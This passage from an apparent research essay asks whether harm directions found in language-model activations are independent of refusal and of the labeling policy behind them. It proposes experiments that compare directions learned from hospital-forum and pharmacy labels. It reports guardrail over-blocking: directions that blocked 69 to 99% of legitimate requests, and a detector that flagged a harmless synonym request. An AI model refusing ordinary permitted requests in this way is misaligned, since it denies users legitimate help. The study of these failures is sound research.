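*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) could distinguish ten categories of harm at the last token of the prompt, where refusal is supposed to be represented, so harm and refusal are not cleanly divided between the two tokens. A low cosine between two directions is also weak evidence that they represent separate concepts. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) computed two directions from the same labeled requests, one from all the tokens of the request and one from only the last token of the prompt. Both detected harm well, but they were 73 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.29. Some of the angle between "harm" and "refusal" may therefore come from which tokens researchers measure.

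Llorente-Saguer also provides some of the best evidence that the harm signal doesn't depend on refusal. The direction detected harm in models without chat training, and almost as well in models that other people had modified to stop refusing.

### A verdict without an action

These results show that assessing a request and acting on it can be separated inside a model. The separation claim is about an earlier step, between describing an item and reaching a verdict. A model that answers "Certainly" when asked whether a request could cause harm may already have judged the request by some default standard, with refusal as the action that usually follows. Similarly, a moderator who thinks a post breaks the rules but leaves it up has separated judging from acting, but hasn't described the post neutrally.

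*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers some evidence that language models represent moral content separately from refusal. In OLMo-3, activations that distinguish moral from neutral stories formed during the initial training on general text, while the refusal direction mostly formed later, when the developers trained the model as a chatbot. Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping more of the moral content changed the model's moral judgments further, but the effect on refusal leveled off at about that of a single harm direction. Llama's refusals, however, seemed to depend on broader moral content.

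OLMo-3 therefore represents more about right and wrong than it uses when refusing, and an operator with a different policy might be able to use the rest. But general text is full of people's moral opinions, so what a model learned before its developers trained it to refuse isn't necessarily neutral.

### What the labels bring with them

Every harm direction in these studies came from examples that someone had already labeled harmful or harmless. JailbreakBench, a widely used set, includes among its harmful examples a request for a defamatory article about a U.S. president's heroin addiction, which a satirical magazine might allow. As with labels for guardrails, whether an example is labeled harmful depends on who is judging and what they were asked.

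The labels can also correlate with accidental features of the data. Llorente-Saguer had to strip the final punctuation from every request, because the harmful ones in one dataset all ended with a period and the harmless ones in another usually didn't. Maruyama and Pace could tell harmful from harmless requests more than 90% of the time using an untrained model with random weights. After they reworded the test requests, accuracy was only 60 to 80% for early versions of the model.

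Wording may explain much of the harm signal in trained models too. Mishra and colleagues tested detectors on harmful requests reworded to seem harmless and harmless ones reworded to seem harmful. A simple detector trained on activations at the end of the instruction scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one 81% of the time. The figure was 79% for a detector trained on the same labels but using only a small separate model's numerical summary of the text. For Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from their harm direction, it was 65%, compared with 75% for a classifier based on word frequencies and trained on the same amount of data. Latent Guard flagged a harmless request for synonyms of "happy" that a student could "murder" in an essay.

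Activations did have one clear advantage when harmful requests came with a respectable-sounding justification. On these, the simple detector beat its text-only counterpart by 11 points, so activations probably contain something about harm that the summary misses. Activations can also make good guardrails. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined signals from many layers into a detector that substantially outperformed the best open guard models. But accuracy, like agreement between labelers, doesn't show that the signal is free of policy.

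Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, gives more direct evidence that the labeled examples determine what a direction detects. Schwarz treats "harmful" and "harmless" as a "policy label" that depends on the text, the user's intent and the context, including the user's authorization. Schwarz found directions in five models by comparing obviously harmful requests with ordinary ones, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests about the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. The directions caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones, apparently because they had learned to detect dangerous topics. New detectors trained on matched pairs could distinguish harmful from legitimate requests in all three models tested, so the activations contained the necessary information even though the directions found from the original examples missed it.

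A direction learned from labeled requests gives every disputed post a score, even though nobody has agreed on what that score should be. A defender of separation could answer that the direction doesn't favor any policy, because researchers usually start from requests that nearly every policy forbids, such as bomb-making. Conflicting policies may agree on those labels, but that doesn't settle how disputed posts should be scored.

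### Finding the direction under two policies

None of these studies compares harm directions found under conflicting policies. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) comes closest. In one of its datasets, each piece of content appears twice, once with a policy clause that it breaks and once with a clause that it doesn't. Wu and Wei train detectors on the activations to tell the two cases apart, and find that the detectors make fewer errors on larger models. As with PolicyShiftGuard's matched pairs, a detector can't get the right answers from the harmfulness of the content alone. But each detector covers all the clauses, so the results don't show what happens to a harm direction when the labeling policy changes.

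To find out, researchers could label the same posts under two policies. Suppose a hospital forum bans dosage advice but allows graphic accounts of surgery, while a pharmacy's website allows the advice but bans the accounts. Both ban threats. The researchers would then compute a harm direction from each set of labels and compare the two directions, using the same model, layer and token for both.

The cosine alone could mislead them. Let *h*, *a* and *b* be the changes in average activations, relative to ordinary posts, for threats, dosage advice and surgery stories. Suppose disputed posts make up a share *q* of both the forbidden and the allowed examples. The two directions are

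hospital forum: (1 − q)h + qa − qb

pharmacy: (1 − q)h − qa + qb

If *h*, *a* and *b* have the same length and are at right angles, the cosine between these directions is

[(1 − q)² − 2q²] / [(1 − q)² + 2q²]

When one post in ten is disputed, the similarity between the two directions is 0.95, so they look almost identical. But the hospital forum's direction scores dosage advice above surgery stories, while the pharmacy's scores it below them.

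The researchers should therefore compare scores on disputed posts, including kinds of posts missing from both sets of examples, such as advice about herbal remedies. They should also compute several directions from different samples labeled under one policy, to see how much directions vary when the policy stays the same. Then they could steer the model with each direction and ask it, with neutral answer choices, whether a piece of dosage advice could cause harm. If the hospital forum's direction makes the model more likely to answer yes and the pharmacy's doesn't, the labeling policy has become part of the "harm" direction. If both have the same effect, the labels probably only helped to locate something the model already represented.

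A second experiment could test guardrails that read a policy. Researchers would use posts that both policies treat alike to find a harm direction, then show the guardrail the lisinopril post once after each policy. The policy must come first because most language models can't use later text when they process earlier tokens. If the harm score at the end of the post stays the same and only the signal for the verdict changes, the guardrail may well be assessing harm first and applying the policy afterward. If the harm score changes with the policy, what the guardrail detects as harm already depends on what the operator has forbidden.
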